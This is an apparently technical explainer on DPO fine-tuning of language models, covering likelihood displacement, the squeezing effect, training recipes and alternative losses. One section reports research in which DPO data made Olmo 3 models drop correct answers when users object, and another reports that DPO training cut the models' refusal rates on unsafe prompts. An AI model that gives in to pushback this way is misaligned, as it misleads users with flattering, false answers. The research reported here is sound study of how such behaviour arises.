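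For longer responses, the similarity of the hidden vectors matters too. Razin and colleagues measure it with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If H_c and H_r are the sums of the hidden vectors over all positions of the chosen and rejected responses, then

CHES = H_c · H_r − ‖H_c‖²

A high CHES score means that the model represents the two responses similarly. To test the score, they sorted UltraFeedback by it, took five subsets of 512 pairs from the lowest scores to the highest, and trained on each separately. The log-probability of the chosen responses rose in the lowest-scoring subset and fell further as the scores increased. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict displacement.

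In a more practical experiment, Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to increase refusals in two models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They sampled two responses from the model for each unsafe prompt and labeled refusals as preferred over non-refusals. When both responses were of the same kind, a reward model chose the preferred one. Both responses were refusals for more than 70% of prompts, so DPO mostly trained the models to prefer one refusal to another. After training, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. It fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

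These data were on-policy, meaning the responses came from the model being trained, so sampling from the model does not prevent this kind of displacement. It may even make displacement more common, since two samples from the same model tend to be similar.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe another way DPO can lower the probability of good responses, which they call the squeezing effect. It follows from the softmax function and depends on how unlikely the rejected response is.

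When a step of size s lowers the log-probability of a rejected token at one position in the text, that token's logit falls by s(1 − p), where p is its probability. Every other token's logit rises by s times that token's probability, so likely tokens get a larger boost than unlikely ones. The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. A token whose logit rose only slightly can therefore lose probability, because the leading token's logit rose by more.

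The table applies a step with s = 1 to four tokens. Real steps are much smaller, but they accumulate.

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.700 | 0.803 | 0.595 |
| B | 0.200 | 0.139 | 0.280 |
| C | 0.090 | 0.056 | 0.113 |
| D | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

Lowering the probability of D, which was already unlikely, frees only 0.008, but A gains 0.103. Nearly all of that gain comes from B and C, which training never targeted. Lowering the probability of A instead raises the probabilities of all three other tokens.

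For small steps, a token other than the rejected one gains probability exactly when its probability is above a threshold, and loses if it is below. The threshold is the sum of the squares of all the token probabilities, minus the rejected token's probability. When D is the rejected token, the threshold is 0.538 − 0.010 = 0.528, and only A is above it. When A is the rejected token, the threshold is negative and every other token gains. The threshold is higher when the distribution is more peaked and when the rejected token is less likely. Language models usually produce peaked distributions, and a rejected response written by a different model often contains tokens that are unlikely under the policy. Under these conditions, pushing down rejected responses concentrates probability on the tokens that were already most likely, which also lowers the model's entropy.

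The proof covers only the push on the rejected response. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the push on the chosen response cancels the squeeze wherever the two responses share the same preceding text. Squeezing must therefore come from positions after the responses diverge, and its effect on other text depends on how the network generalises.

Their experiments suggest that it does spread. They trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs from either Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human preferences about dialogues, or UltraFeedback, and tracked the log-probabilities of many responses outside the training data. In the DPO run they describe in most detail, the chosen response, the rejected response and ChatGPT's rephrasings of both all became less likely. To find where the probability had gone, they added up the log-probability of the model's top-ranked token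 at each position in the chosen response. This sum rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs, which shows that the model became much more certain of its top choice at each step. The top-ranked tokens don't form a text that the model would write, though, because the model predicted each one from the chosen response's preceding words and not its own. The responses' probabilities fell faster when the models had been through more SFT beforehand, as one would expect if SFT makes the distribution more peaked.

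The probability of the chosen response sometimes rises at first and falls later. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) explains this by the same mechanism. As training makes the rejected response less likely, each further push down on it has a stronger squeezing effect.

In more recent measurements, the size of the effect varies widely. For *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained four models on the same two datasets for five to six epochs. With Pythia-410M on Anthropic-HH, the chosen response's log-probability fell by 11.90 and the rejected one's by 26.35, while that of the model's top-ranked tokens rose by 5.85. On the same dataset, the chosen response's log-probability fell by 6.24 with Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 with LLaMA-7B, a model of similar size. With LLaMA-7B on UltraFeedback, it rose by 1.13.

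### Repairs

The most direct fix is to add the SFT loss on the chosen response, −λ log π(chosen | x), to the DPO loss, with λ as its coefficient. In the example where the chosen response's log-probability falls from −100 to −110, the DPO loss falls by 0.644 and the added term rises by 10λ, so any λ above 0.064 would give that outcome a higher total loss than no training. Unlike the DPO gradient, the added term's gradient doesn't vanish when the margin becomes large. DPO-Positive (DPOP), by Pal and others, instead adds a penalty that applies only when the chosen response's log-probability falls below the reference model's.

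In their refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues prevented the drop in refusal rates by adding an SFT term. Removing pairs with similar responses raised the rates more, but required discarding most of the data. They kept the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and the method worked when they kept up to 15%. Beyond that, refusal rates fell again. DPO caused no displacement on a separate set of human-labelled responses from many different models, which suggests that collecting clearly different responses is better than filtering afterwards.

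Ren and Sutherland propose running SFT on both the chosen and rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected responses are no longer unlikely when DPO starts pushing them down. Before DPO, the resulting model won only 47% of comparisons with the ordinary SFT model. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% of comparisons with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. When Mouiche and Bahi tried the same method on Pythia-410M, the chosen response still fell by 12.20, slightly more than with plain DPO. The method may improve responses without achieving its purpose of preventing this fall.

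Mouiche and Bahi instead weaken the push on a rejected response once it has become unlikely. Their loss multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a gate:

g = σ( α(s − τ) )

Here s is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the rejected response's tokens, and the default settings are τ = 0.10 and α = 50. The gate g is about 0.99 when s is 0.20, 0.5 when s is 0.10, and 0.02 when s is 0.02. Training treats g as a constant, so it can't lower the loss by changing the gate. The gate also makes the margin inside the loss smaller, which keeps the pair's weight high, so training continues to push up the probability of the chosen response.

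The table gives changes in log-probability on Pythia-410M with Anthropic-HH. Cal-DPO is an earlier variant that pulls each implicit reward towards a fixed target.

| Method | Gap between chosen and rejected | Chosen | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gated DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

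IPO and gated DPO separate the chosen response from the rejected one equally well, but gated DPO loses much less probability elsewhere. Cal-DPO comes close to gated DPO without a gate. In all eight combinations of model and dataset, gating made the chosen response more likely than before training.

It is uncertain whether this produces better responses. Mouiche and Bahi had GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 compare outputs on only 30 prompts. The gated versions won more than half of the comparisons in all 32 configurations, with win rates from 52.0% to 68.7%. But the configurations reuse the same prompts, and they report no human judgements or standard benchmarks.

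### When a falling chosen probability is harmless

A label records only which of two responses is better, and the optimal policy may need to make both less likely. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, A and C have equal rewards, so people choose A over C half the time. The optimal policy still lowers A's probability from 0.50 to 0.17, because B is better than both. In general, the optimal RLHF policy lowers the probability of every response whose reward is below β log Z(x), however many comparisons that response has won.

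For long responses, the probability of one exact wording also matters little. A response with a log-probability of −100 has a chance of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ of being sampled, so nobody would see it before or after training. If its lost probability goes to thousands of other wordings of an equally good answer, users won't notice any change. Since DPO has improved many models' ability to follow instructions, Razin and colleagues infer that displacement is often benign in such training.

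The size of the fall in a chosen response's probability is a poor guide to the harm. In the one-token experiments, Llama-3-8B's probability of the chosen "Yes" fell by 0.96, but it went mainly to other spellings of the same word. Gemma-2B's probability of the chosen "No" fell by only 0.21, but some of that went to "yes" and "Yeah". To tell these cases apart, developers have to sample responses from the trained model and check their content, as Razin and colleagues did when they counted refusals.

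## Data and settings that decide how well DPO works

A DPO run needs a reference model, a value of β, a learning rate, a set of preference pairs and a stopping point. These choices interact, because how far the policy drifts from the reference model depends on the learning rate and the amount of training as well as on β.

The Allen Institute for AI has published two unusually detailed recipes. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes training Llama 3.1 base models to follow instructions, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) does the same for models that the institute trained from scratch. Both recipes use DPO after SFT and before reinforcement learning, with the SFT model as the reference model. The table's settings for Olmo 3 come from *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues,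 2026), which reused them for its own experiments.

| Setting | Tülu 3 8B | Tülu 3 70B | Olmo 3 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Peak learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Pairs | 271,409 | 334,302 | 259,922 |
| Passes over the data | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum length in tokens | 2,048 | 2,048 | 16,384 |

One pass over the data for Tülu 3 8B takes about 2,100 updates with batches of 128 pairs, and took ten hours on eight H100 GPUs. DPO produces a large share of these models' gains after SFT. At the DPO stage, Olmo 3 7B Instruct's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 21.8% to 43.3%, and its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 65.1% to 79.6%. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell slightly, from 20.0% to 18.8%.

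### Length and the size of β

A response's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, so a long response can move the margin more than a short one even if the policy has changed equally at every token. For example, if the chosen response has 500 tokens, the rejected one has 50, and training makes every token in both 1% more likely, the log-ratios are about 5 and 0.5. With β = 0.1, the margin is then 0.45 and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.493, although the policy has learned nothing about which response is better. If every token becomes 1% less likely instead, the margin is −0.45 and the loss rises to 0.943.

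This matters because the chosen response is usually the longer one. Language models used as judges tend to favour longer answers. Ettinger and colleagues made pairs by taking the chosen response from a large model and the rejected one from a small model. They found that the chosen responses also tended to be longer, because larger models write more. Models trained on such pairs often learn to write longer responses.

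Length-normalised DPO divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response, written |y|:

margin = (β / |chosen|) · log( π_θ(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x) ) − (β / |rejected|) · log( π_θ(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x) )

In the example, both terms now equal 0.01β, so the margin stays at 0 and the uniform change earns nothing.

The β of 5 in the table is on a different scale from the usual 0.1 because it is divided by the response's length in tokens. For a 50-token response, 5 divided by 50 is 0.1, so the log-ratio has the same weight as in standard DPO. For a 500-token response, the weight is only 0.01, so the log-ratio has to change by 100 to add 1 to the margin, compared with 10 under standard DPO with β = 0.1. A normalised β of 5 therefore permits more drift on long responses than the usual setting does.

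Normalising by length also breaks the exact link with RLHF. The term β log Z(x), which cancels in the derivation of DPO, becomes β log Z(x) / |y|, which no longer cancels when the two responses differ in length. The case for the variant therefore has to rest on experimental results.

Developers can also limit length differences in the data. For Olmo 3 Instruct, Ettinger and colleagues kept only those chat and multi-turn pairs whose responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens. They did not apply this limit to other types of data, since longer answers help with reasoning tasks.

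### What Tülu 3's comparison shows

Lambert and colleagues chose the length-normalised loss after comparing four methods on UltraFeedback, starting from an early SFT model with an average benchmark score of 55.7. They tested SimPO and PPO at two settings each. SimPO, which uses no reference model, scored 51.8 and 52.9, and PPO scored 54.5 and 55.5. The table gives all their runs with the two forms of DPO.

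| Loss | Learning rate | β | Passes | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalised | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 | 3 | 46.8 |
| Length-normalised | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 | 3 | 53.4 |
| Length-normalised | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalised | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 15 | 3 | 55.7 |
| Length-normalised | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 | 3 | 56.1 |
| Length-normalised | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 | 1 | 57.3 |

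They concluded that only length-normalised DPO improved on the SFT model. But they ran it six times and standard DPO only once, with three passes over the data. At three passes and the same learning rate, the normalised loss with β = 5 did worse than standard DPO. The normalised loss scored best with a single pass, which they never tried with the standard loss. Its scores varied by 10.5 points depending on the settings, while its best run beat standard DPO by 2.1 points. The comparison is much better evidence that settings matter than that one loss is better than the other.

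With three passes, raising β from 2 to 15 brings the score back up to 55.7, where the SFT model started. Cutting the learning rate to a fifth or the number of passes to one also helps. Each change makes the policy move less, which suggests that most of these runs had moved it too far.

The best learning rate also depends on the data. For the 70B model, Lambert and colleagues compared 5 × 10⁻⁷ with 2 × 10⁻⁷ on two mixes of preference data. The higher rate was 1.6 points better on an early mix and 3.2 points worse on the final one. A researcher who tunes the learning rate on one dataset and then uses that rate to compare datasets or losses can easily rank them wrongly.

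### Over-training

The DPO loss can keep falling even when the model's responses aren't improving, so it isn't a reliable way to decide when to stop training. When Ettinger and colleagues varied the number of preference pairs for Olmo 3, benchmark performance did not rise steadily with more data, and they found early stopping important. They tuned dataset size along with the learning rate, and chose the final model based on its benchmark scores and their reading of its answers to a set of test questions.

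Training on a smaller dataset differs somewhat from stopping a longer run early, because the learning rate in these recipes falls linearly to zero. A run on 100,000 pairs ends with very small updates, while a run on 260,000 pairs stopped at 100,000 is still making large ones.

More data can still help if it includes new prompts, which seem to add information, whereas further updates on old prompts seem mostly to add drift. Lambert and colleagues found that adding pairs with different prompts improved performance. When they instead recombined UltraFeedback's responses, turning 64,000 pairs into 383,000 with no new prompts, the average score barely changed, and scores on AlpacaEval and two other benchmarks fell slightly.

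### UltraFeedback and its successors

UltraFeedback is the dataset behind many of the experiments described so far. It has about 64,000 prompts with four responses to each, written by models of different sizes and families and rated by GPT-4. Lambert and colleagues updated this procedure for Tülu 3:

1. Collect prompts, including some that the model saw during SFT and some that it did not.
2. For each prompt, sample four models from a pool and have each write a response.
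3. Have GPT-4o rate every response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, and average the four ratings.
4. Take the highest-rated response as the chosen one, and pick the rejected one at random from those with lower averages.

Their best mix beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points on the 8B model and 3.3 points on the 70B model. They suspect the gap is wider at 70B because most of UltraFeedback's responses came from models weaker than the one being trained. The choice of judge made little difference. With 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 57.3, and training on labels from Llama 3.1 70B, the weakest of five judges, gave 56.6.

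Adding on-policy responses also raised the average. Here, "on-policy" means that only one response in each pair came from the SFT model and the other from a different model. This avoids pairing two samples from the same model, a practice Razin and colleagues linked to likelihood displacement. These pairs make up only 7% of the data in the final 8B mix.

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared five public datasets using the same training settings. They started from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, both already fine-tuned on Tülu 3's SFT data, and averaged scores across 14 benchmarks.

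| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| Tülu 3 preference data | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| ORPO | 52.1 | 58.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 57.0 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 |

Average scores hide the uneven effects of a specialised dataset. Code-Preference-Pairs raised the Llama model's score on HumanEval, a coding test, from 57.9% to 70.7%, but lowered its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 55.0% to 45.1%. The datasets also differ in size, so the table can't separate the effect of the pairs' quality from the effect of their number. Fixed settings may also suit some datasets better than others, as Tülu 3's learning-rate tests showed.

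Djuhera and colleagues then scored every pair with a separate reward model. In every dataset except the code one, it scored the chosen response higher in only 70–80% of pairs. They interpret the rest as misaligned labels, and some surely are, but human labelers agree with each other at about the same rate, so many of these pairs may be close calls. They used these scores, along with ratings of prompt quality and task type, to select pairs from all five datasets for a new one, UltraMix. It is 30% smaller than the Tülu 3 data, and they report better results with it on key benchmarks.

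### The gap between the two responses

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model can learn from the difference in quality (the delta) between a chosen and a rejected response, even when both are worse than what it can already write.

Their simplest test used the number of bold section headings in place of quality. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote 5.9 headings per response on average. SFT on responses with three headings reduced this to 4.4, as expected from imitation. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, while pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged at 6.1. The experiment supports the hypothesis, but it also shows a danger, because the model followed the direction of the preference far past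 anything in the data.

They then applied the idea to the 8B Tülu 3 SFT model. They kept Tülu 3's prompts but generated every chosen response with Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct and every rejected one with the 1.5B version. They used no judge, which saved roughly $10,000 in GPT-4o ratings. The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks.

| Preference data | Score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Score after DPO |
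|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3 preference data | several models | 63.0 |

Preference pairs made with Qwen 2.5 3B as the teacher matched data that relied on much stronger models, but the averages understate the teacher's ability. It scored 63.1% on MATH, twice the 31.2% of the student SFT model, so the student's rise to 42.6% could be ordinary learning from a better model. IFEval, which tests whether responses obey exact instructions, is a clearer case because the student started at 71.3%, above the teacher's 64.0%, and still rose to 78.6%.

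Geng and colleagues tested how large the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses should be by building 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models, always preferring the larger model's response. Scores after DPO rose with the gap in GPT-4o's ratings until it reached about 0.55 on the five-point scale, then levelled off. The quality of the chosen responses mattered much less once it was around the student's own level, but chosen responses from the 1.5B model, which were below that level, produced smaller gains than their gap predicted. Two datasets made the student worse than before training, and both paired chosen responses from the 72B model with rejected ones from a slightly smaller model, either the 32B or the 14B. Chosen and rejected responses both became less likely during training, and Geng and colleagues suggest that making rejected responses less likely when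 they were far better than the student's own taught it to avoid good behaviour.

A short calculation shows why training on a difference can carry a model past its teachers. Suppose one model writes every chosen response, with probabilities p_C, and another writes every rejected response, with probabilities p_R. As Blank and colleagues point out, the reward that best explains the labels is then log(p_C / p_R). Putting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives

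π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · ( p_C(y | x) / p_R(y | x) )^(1/β)

Suppose a habit appears in 20% of the chosen model's responses, 5% of the rejected model's and 10% of the student's. DPO with β = 1 multiplies the student's odds of showing the habit by (0.20/0.05) / (0.80/0.95), or 4.75. This raises the student's rate to 35%, above the chosen model's 20%, and a lower β would raise it further. The same happens with any difference between the two models, including those nobody wanted the student to learn.

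Geng and colleagues prove a related result for logistic regression. The gap between two weak teachers points a stronger student in the right direction on average, but the student improves only if training stops before the student also learns the teachers' errors.

Olmo 3 relies heavily on this idea. Ettinger and colleagues found that further SFT on responses from Qwen3 32B made their reasoning model worse, while DPO that preferred those responses to ones from Qwen3 0.6B made it better. For the Instruct model, they first updated the UltraFeedback procedure with a better judge and stronger response models, but this gave no improvement over their older data. They suspected that the responses were all too good to provide enough contrast, so they included responses from weak models for every prompt and used the worst response as the rejected one. Half of the Instruct data comes from this judged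 procedure, and nearly all the rest comes from pairing responses from Qwen3 32B with ones from Qwen3 0.6B.

### Sycophantic agreement in Olmo 3

In August 2026, Blank and colleagues reported that this data increased sycophantic agreement, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. They took 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then challenged each answer in 11 ways, such as asking "Are you sure?" or claiming that an expert disagreed. Olmo 3 7B switched to a wrong answer 12.5% of the time after SFT, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after the final reinforcement learning stage.

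To find the cause, they retrained the SFT model on parts of the DPO data:

| Training after SFT | Rate of switching to a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| SFT on the chosen responses | 21.3% |
| DPO on the judged pairs only | 21.1% |
| DPO on the Qwen3 32B over 0.6B pairs only | 38.1% |
| DPO on the same pairs with the labels swapped | 0.6% |

Qwen3 32B gave in 13.6% of the time and Qwen3 0.6B only 0.6%. The student trained on their difference gave in 38.1% of the time, nearly three times as often as the more sycophantic teacher, an overshoot of the kind the formula above predicts. Swapping the labels so that the 0.6B model's responses were preferred also damaged the student in other ways, so that result is less informative than it looks. The student's accuracy on the full question set fell from 56% to 39%, partly because it often failed to state an answer within the length limit.

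They also trained students on 15 other pairs of teachers from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' rates of sycophantic agreement explained about three quarters of the variance in the students' rates (R² = 0.76). Individual pairs can depart from this trend. For example, Llama 3.2 3B and 1B had similar rates of sycophantic agreement, but training a student to prefer the 3B model's responses over the 1B model's raised its rate to 21.9%.

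The most convincing test used Tülu 3. Its published 8B model became slightly less sycophantic during DPO, with the rate falling from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues kept the SFT model and the prompts but replaced the responses with ones from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B, the rate rose to 27.0%. The source of the responses must therefore account for the difference.

Reading the data would not have revealed the problem. Only 4% of the Olmo 3 pairs are multi-turn conversations, and only 11 pairs involve a user correcting a fact. A judge model found agreement with the user's stated view in 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. The signal seems to be spread thinly across the whole dataset. A method that compares the model's internal activations was used to find the pairs most responsible, but removing as many as 60,000 of them did not reduce the behaviour. Random samples of the Qwen3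 pairs also suggest that the signal is widespread, since the rate of the behaviour was 14.3% with 10,000 pairs, 27.3% with 50,000 and 33.0% with 100,000.

Changing the loss didn't help either. Six alternatives to DPO, including IPO and SimPO, produced rates from 32% to 45% on the full Olmo 3 data.

This finding about DPO and sycophancy covers only models of 7 and 8 billion parameters answering multiple-choice questions, and it depends on how the user objects. When the user objected by naming a specific wrong answer, Olmo 3 7B gave way 97.5% of the time after SFT and 96.7% after DPO. The authors recommend choosing teachers with similar levels of sycophancy, which in practice means drawing responses from a large pool of models and having a judge select them. That brings back some of the work that pairing a large model with a small one was meant to avoid.

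## Losses proposed to improve on DPO

For one preference pair, the DPO loss is −log σ(s_c − s_r), where s_c and s_r are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. Researchers have proposed dozens of variants since 2023. Most of them change how the loss scores a response, whether it needs paired data, how it accounts for labels that may be wrong, or how it combines the two scores. For example, IPO keeps DPO's scores but replaces −log σ with the squared distance between s_c − s_r and a target.

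### Removing the reference model

DPO scores a response by how much its probability has changed since the reference model. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, proposed scoring it by its average log-probability per token under the policy alone:

L_SimPO = −log σ( (β/|chosen|) · log π_θ(chosen | x) − (β/|rejected|) · log π_θ(rejected | x) − γ )

The constant γ is a target margin. The chosen response's score has to exceed the rejected one's by γ before the loss falls below 0.693. The paper recommends a β of 2 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5.

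The main criticism of DPO in the SimPO paper is that the implicit reward can rank a pair correctly while the policy still gives the rejected response a higher likelihood per token. After DPO training on UltraFeedback, this was true of almost half the training pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly.

A made-up pair shows how the two losses can disagree. The chosen response has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 50.

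| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference model | −200 | −40 |
| Log-probability under the policy | −190 | −45 |
| DPO score (β = 0.1) | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Average log-probability under the policy | −0.95 | −0.90 |
| SimPO score (β = 2) | −1.9 | −1.8 |

The DPO margin is 1.5, so the loss is 0.201 and the pair's weight in the next update is only 0.18. With γ = 1, the expression inside SimPO's σ is −1.9 + 1.8 − 1 = −1.1, so the SimPO loss is 1.387 and the weight is 0.75. DPO measures only how training has moved the two responses, and both have moved in the right direction, but the chosen response is still slightly less likely per token than the rejected one.

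The DPO loss can also be higher than the SimPO loss. Suppose that before training, the model gives the chosen response an average log-probability of −0.5 and the rejected one −1.5. The DPO loss is 0.693, as it is for every pair at the start, while the SimPO loss is 0.313.

Whether DPO's ranking is a fault depends on what one thinks the policy should look like. The optimum of the RLHF objective can leave a rejected response more probable than the chosen one if the reference model favoured it strongly. Meng and colleagues argue that average log-likelihood is roughly what guides generation, but a model that samples one token at a time never compares whole responses by their averages. The case for SimPO therefore rests mainly on its results. In May 2024, Meng and colleagues reported these win rates, using AlpacaEval 2 with length control and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical prompts without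 it:

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, SimPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B after SFT | 15.1% | 21.5% | 10.4% | 16.6% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 26.8% | 32.1% | 16.3% | 21.0% |
| Llama 3 8B after SFT | 18.2% | 22.0% | 15.9% | 23.4% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.3% | 44.7% | 32.6% | 33.8% |

Dividing by length matters more to these results than the target margin. For the first model in the table, setting γ to zero lowered the AlpacaEval score from 21.5% to 16.8%, still above DPO. Removing the division by length lowered it to 11.9%, and the model wrote long, repetitive text. This is because a loss on total log-probabilities would have to make long chosen responses enormously more likely to rank them first. In the example, the chosen response has a total of −190 and the rejected one has −45. DPO avoids the worst of this problem because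 the reference model also gives long responses low log-probabilities, so the ratio cancels much of the difference.

With γ = 0, SimPO is the same as length-normalised DPO with a reference model that gives every token in the vocabulary equal probability. Such a model adds the same constant to both scores, and the constant cancels. Nothing in the loss keeps the policy near the SFT model. Meng and colleagues found that the policy's divergence from the SFT model stayed fairly small anyway, which they attribute to a low learning rate, varied data and the robustness of large models. They acknowledge that a model could in principle reach a low SimPO loss while its text degenerates.

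Dropping the reference model also cut training time by about 20% and peak memory by about 10% compared with a standard DPO implementation. A developer can get much the same memory saving with DPO by computing the reference model's log-probabilities once, before training.

Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) removes the separate SFT stage as well. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, started from a side effect of SFT. When they fine-tuned a small model on chosen responses only, the rejected responses became more likely too, because both kinds of response are in the same style and on the same subjects. Their loss adds a comparison to the SFT loss:

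L_ORPO = −log p(chosen) − λ log σ( log odds(chosen) − log odds(rejected) )

Here p is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, and odds = p / (1 − p). In the example pair, the chosen response has p = 0.387 and odds of 0.631, and the rejected one has p = 0.407 and odds of 0.685. The SFT term is 0.95 and the comparison term is 0.735. With λ = 0.1, one of the values used in the ORPO paper, the comparison term adds only 0.07 to a total loss of 1.02, so ORPO at this setting is mostly SFT with a mild penalty on the rejected response.

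ORPO uses odds rather than probabilities because, its paper reports, a ratio of probabilities suppresses rejected responses too strongly when the model is still learning the task. With odds, training also keeps pushing on likely tokens, since the derivative of a token's log-odds with respect to its own logit is always 1, while that of its log-probability shrinks as the token becomes likely. *RainbowPO* (2024) compares ORPO with contrastive preference optimization (CPO). Both combine an SFT term with a comparison that needs no reference model, but ORPO normalises by length and uses odds.

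In March 2024, Hong and colleagues compared ORPO with DPO on models of 1.3 billion parameters. A reward model scored ORPO's responses higher 70.9% of the time on Anthropic-HH and 57.8% on UltraFeedback. At 125 million parameters, those figures fell to 41.7% and 48.8%. On the original AlpacaEval, the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2 scored 71.8% with ORPO and 50.6% with SFT followed by DPO. But SFT alone scored 48.4%, so DPO had barely improved the model, and their DPO run on Llama 2 7B produced text that they could not evaluate. These results suggest that the DPO baseline was badly tuned, since others had already trained good 7-billion-parameter models with DPO.

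### Learning from single labelled responses

Preference pairs are scarcer than simple approval or disapproval, such as a user's thumbs up or thumbs down on one response. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for this kind of data. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. Let ρ be a response's log-ratio, log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). The loss on one response is

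- λ_D · (1 − σ(β(ρ − z₀))) if the response is desirable
- λ_U · (1 − σ(β(z₀ − ρ))) if it is undesirable

The reference point z₀ is an estimate of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. Sampling from the policy to measure it would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues pair each prompt in a batch with the response to another prompt, average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and set the average to zero if it is negative. They treat z₀ as a constant when computing gradients.

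The reference point does part of what the rejected response does in DPO. With β = 0.1 and λ_D = 1, a desirable response with a log-ratio of 10 has a loss of 0.269 when z₀ is 0. If training has also raised the log-ratios of mismatched responses by 10, z₀ is 10 and the loss is 0.5, the same as before training. Making all text in the style of the data more likely therefore doesn't reduce the loss.

The weights λ_D and λ_U compensate for an imbalance between desirable and undesirable responses in the data. When there are ten undesirable responses for every desirable one, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting λ_D between 10 and 15 and λ_U to 1.

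Unlike DPO, KTO nearly ignores examples that strongly contradict the model. DPO gives a pair with a margin of −5 a weight of 0.99, close to the maximum. The size of a KTO update depends on the slope of σ, which is 0.25 at the reference point but only 0.007 when a desirable response's scaled log-ratio is 5 below it. Ignoring these examples helps if they are mislabelled, but Ethayarajh and colleagues note that it can cause underfitting if they are correct but hard.

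The KTO paper reports that KTO matched or exceeded DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, although the KTO data came from splitting preference pairs. The gains were clearest without SFT, where KTO beat DPO on Llama models of 7 and 30 billion parameters, and DPO produced much longer, rambling responses. After SFT, the two methods performed about equally in the same tests.

One epoch of training on UltraFeedback raised a 7-billion-parameter SFT model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 39.0% to 40.0% with DPO and to 53.5% with KTO. KTO still reached 50.0% when trained on only one response from each pair. Its lead over DPO was far smaller on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge (58.6% against 58.2%), and on HumanEval (30.9% against 30.1%), so the 13.5-point lead on GSM8K is a poor guide to KTO's general advantage.

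The reported advantages of KTO and ORPO did not appear in the SimPO experiments a few months later. Meng and colleagues tuned and tested seven existing alternatives to DPO. Six, including KTO, ORPO and IPO, had lower length-controlled win rates than DPO for all four starting models.

### Noisy labels and graded preferences

DPO treats every label as correct, so a single mistaken label pulls the margin towards infinity just as a correct one does. Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell, a co-author of the DPO paper, described in a 2023 note, assumes that each label is wrong with some small probability ε:

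L = −(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m)

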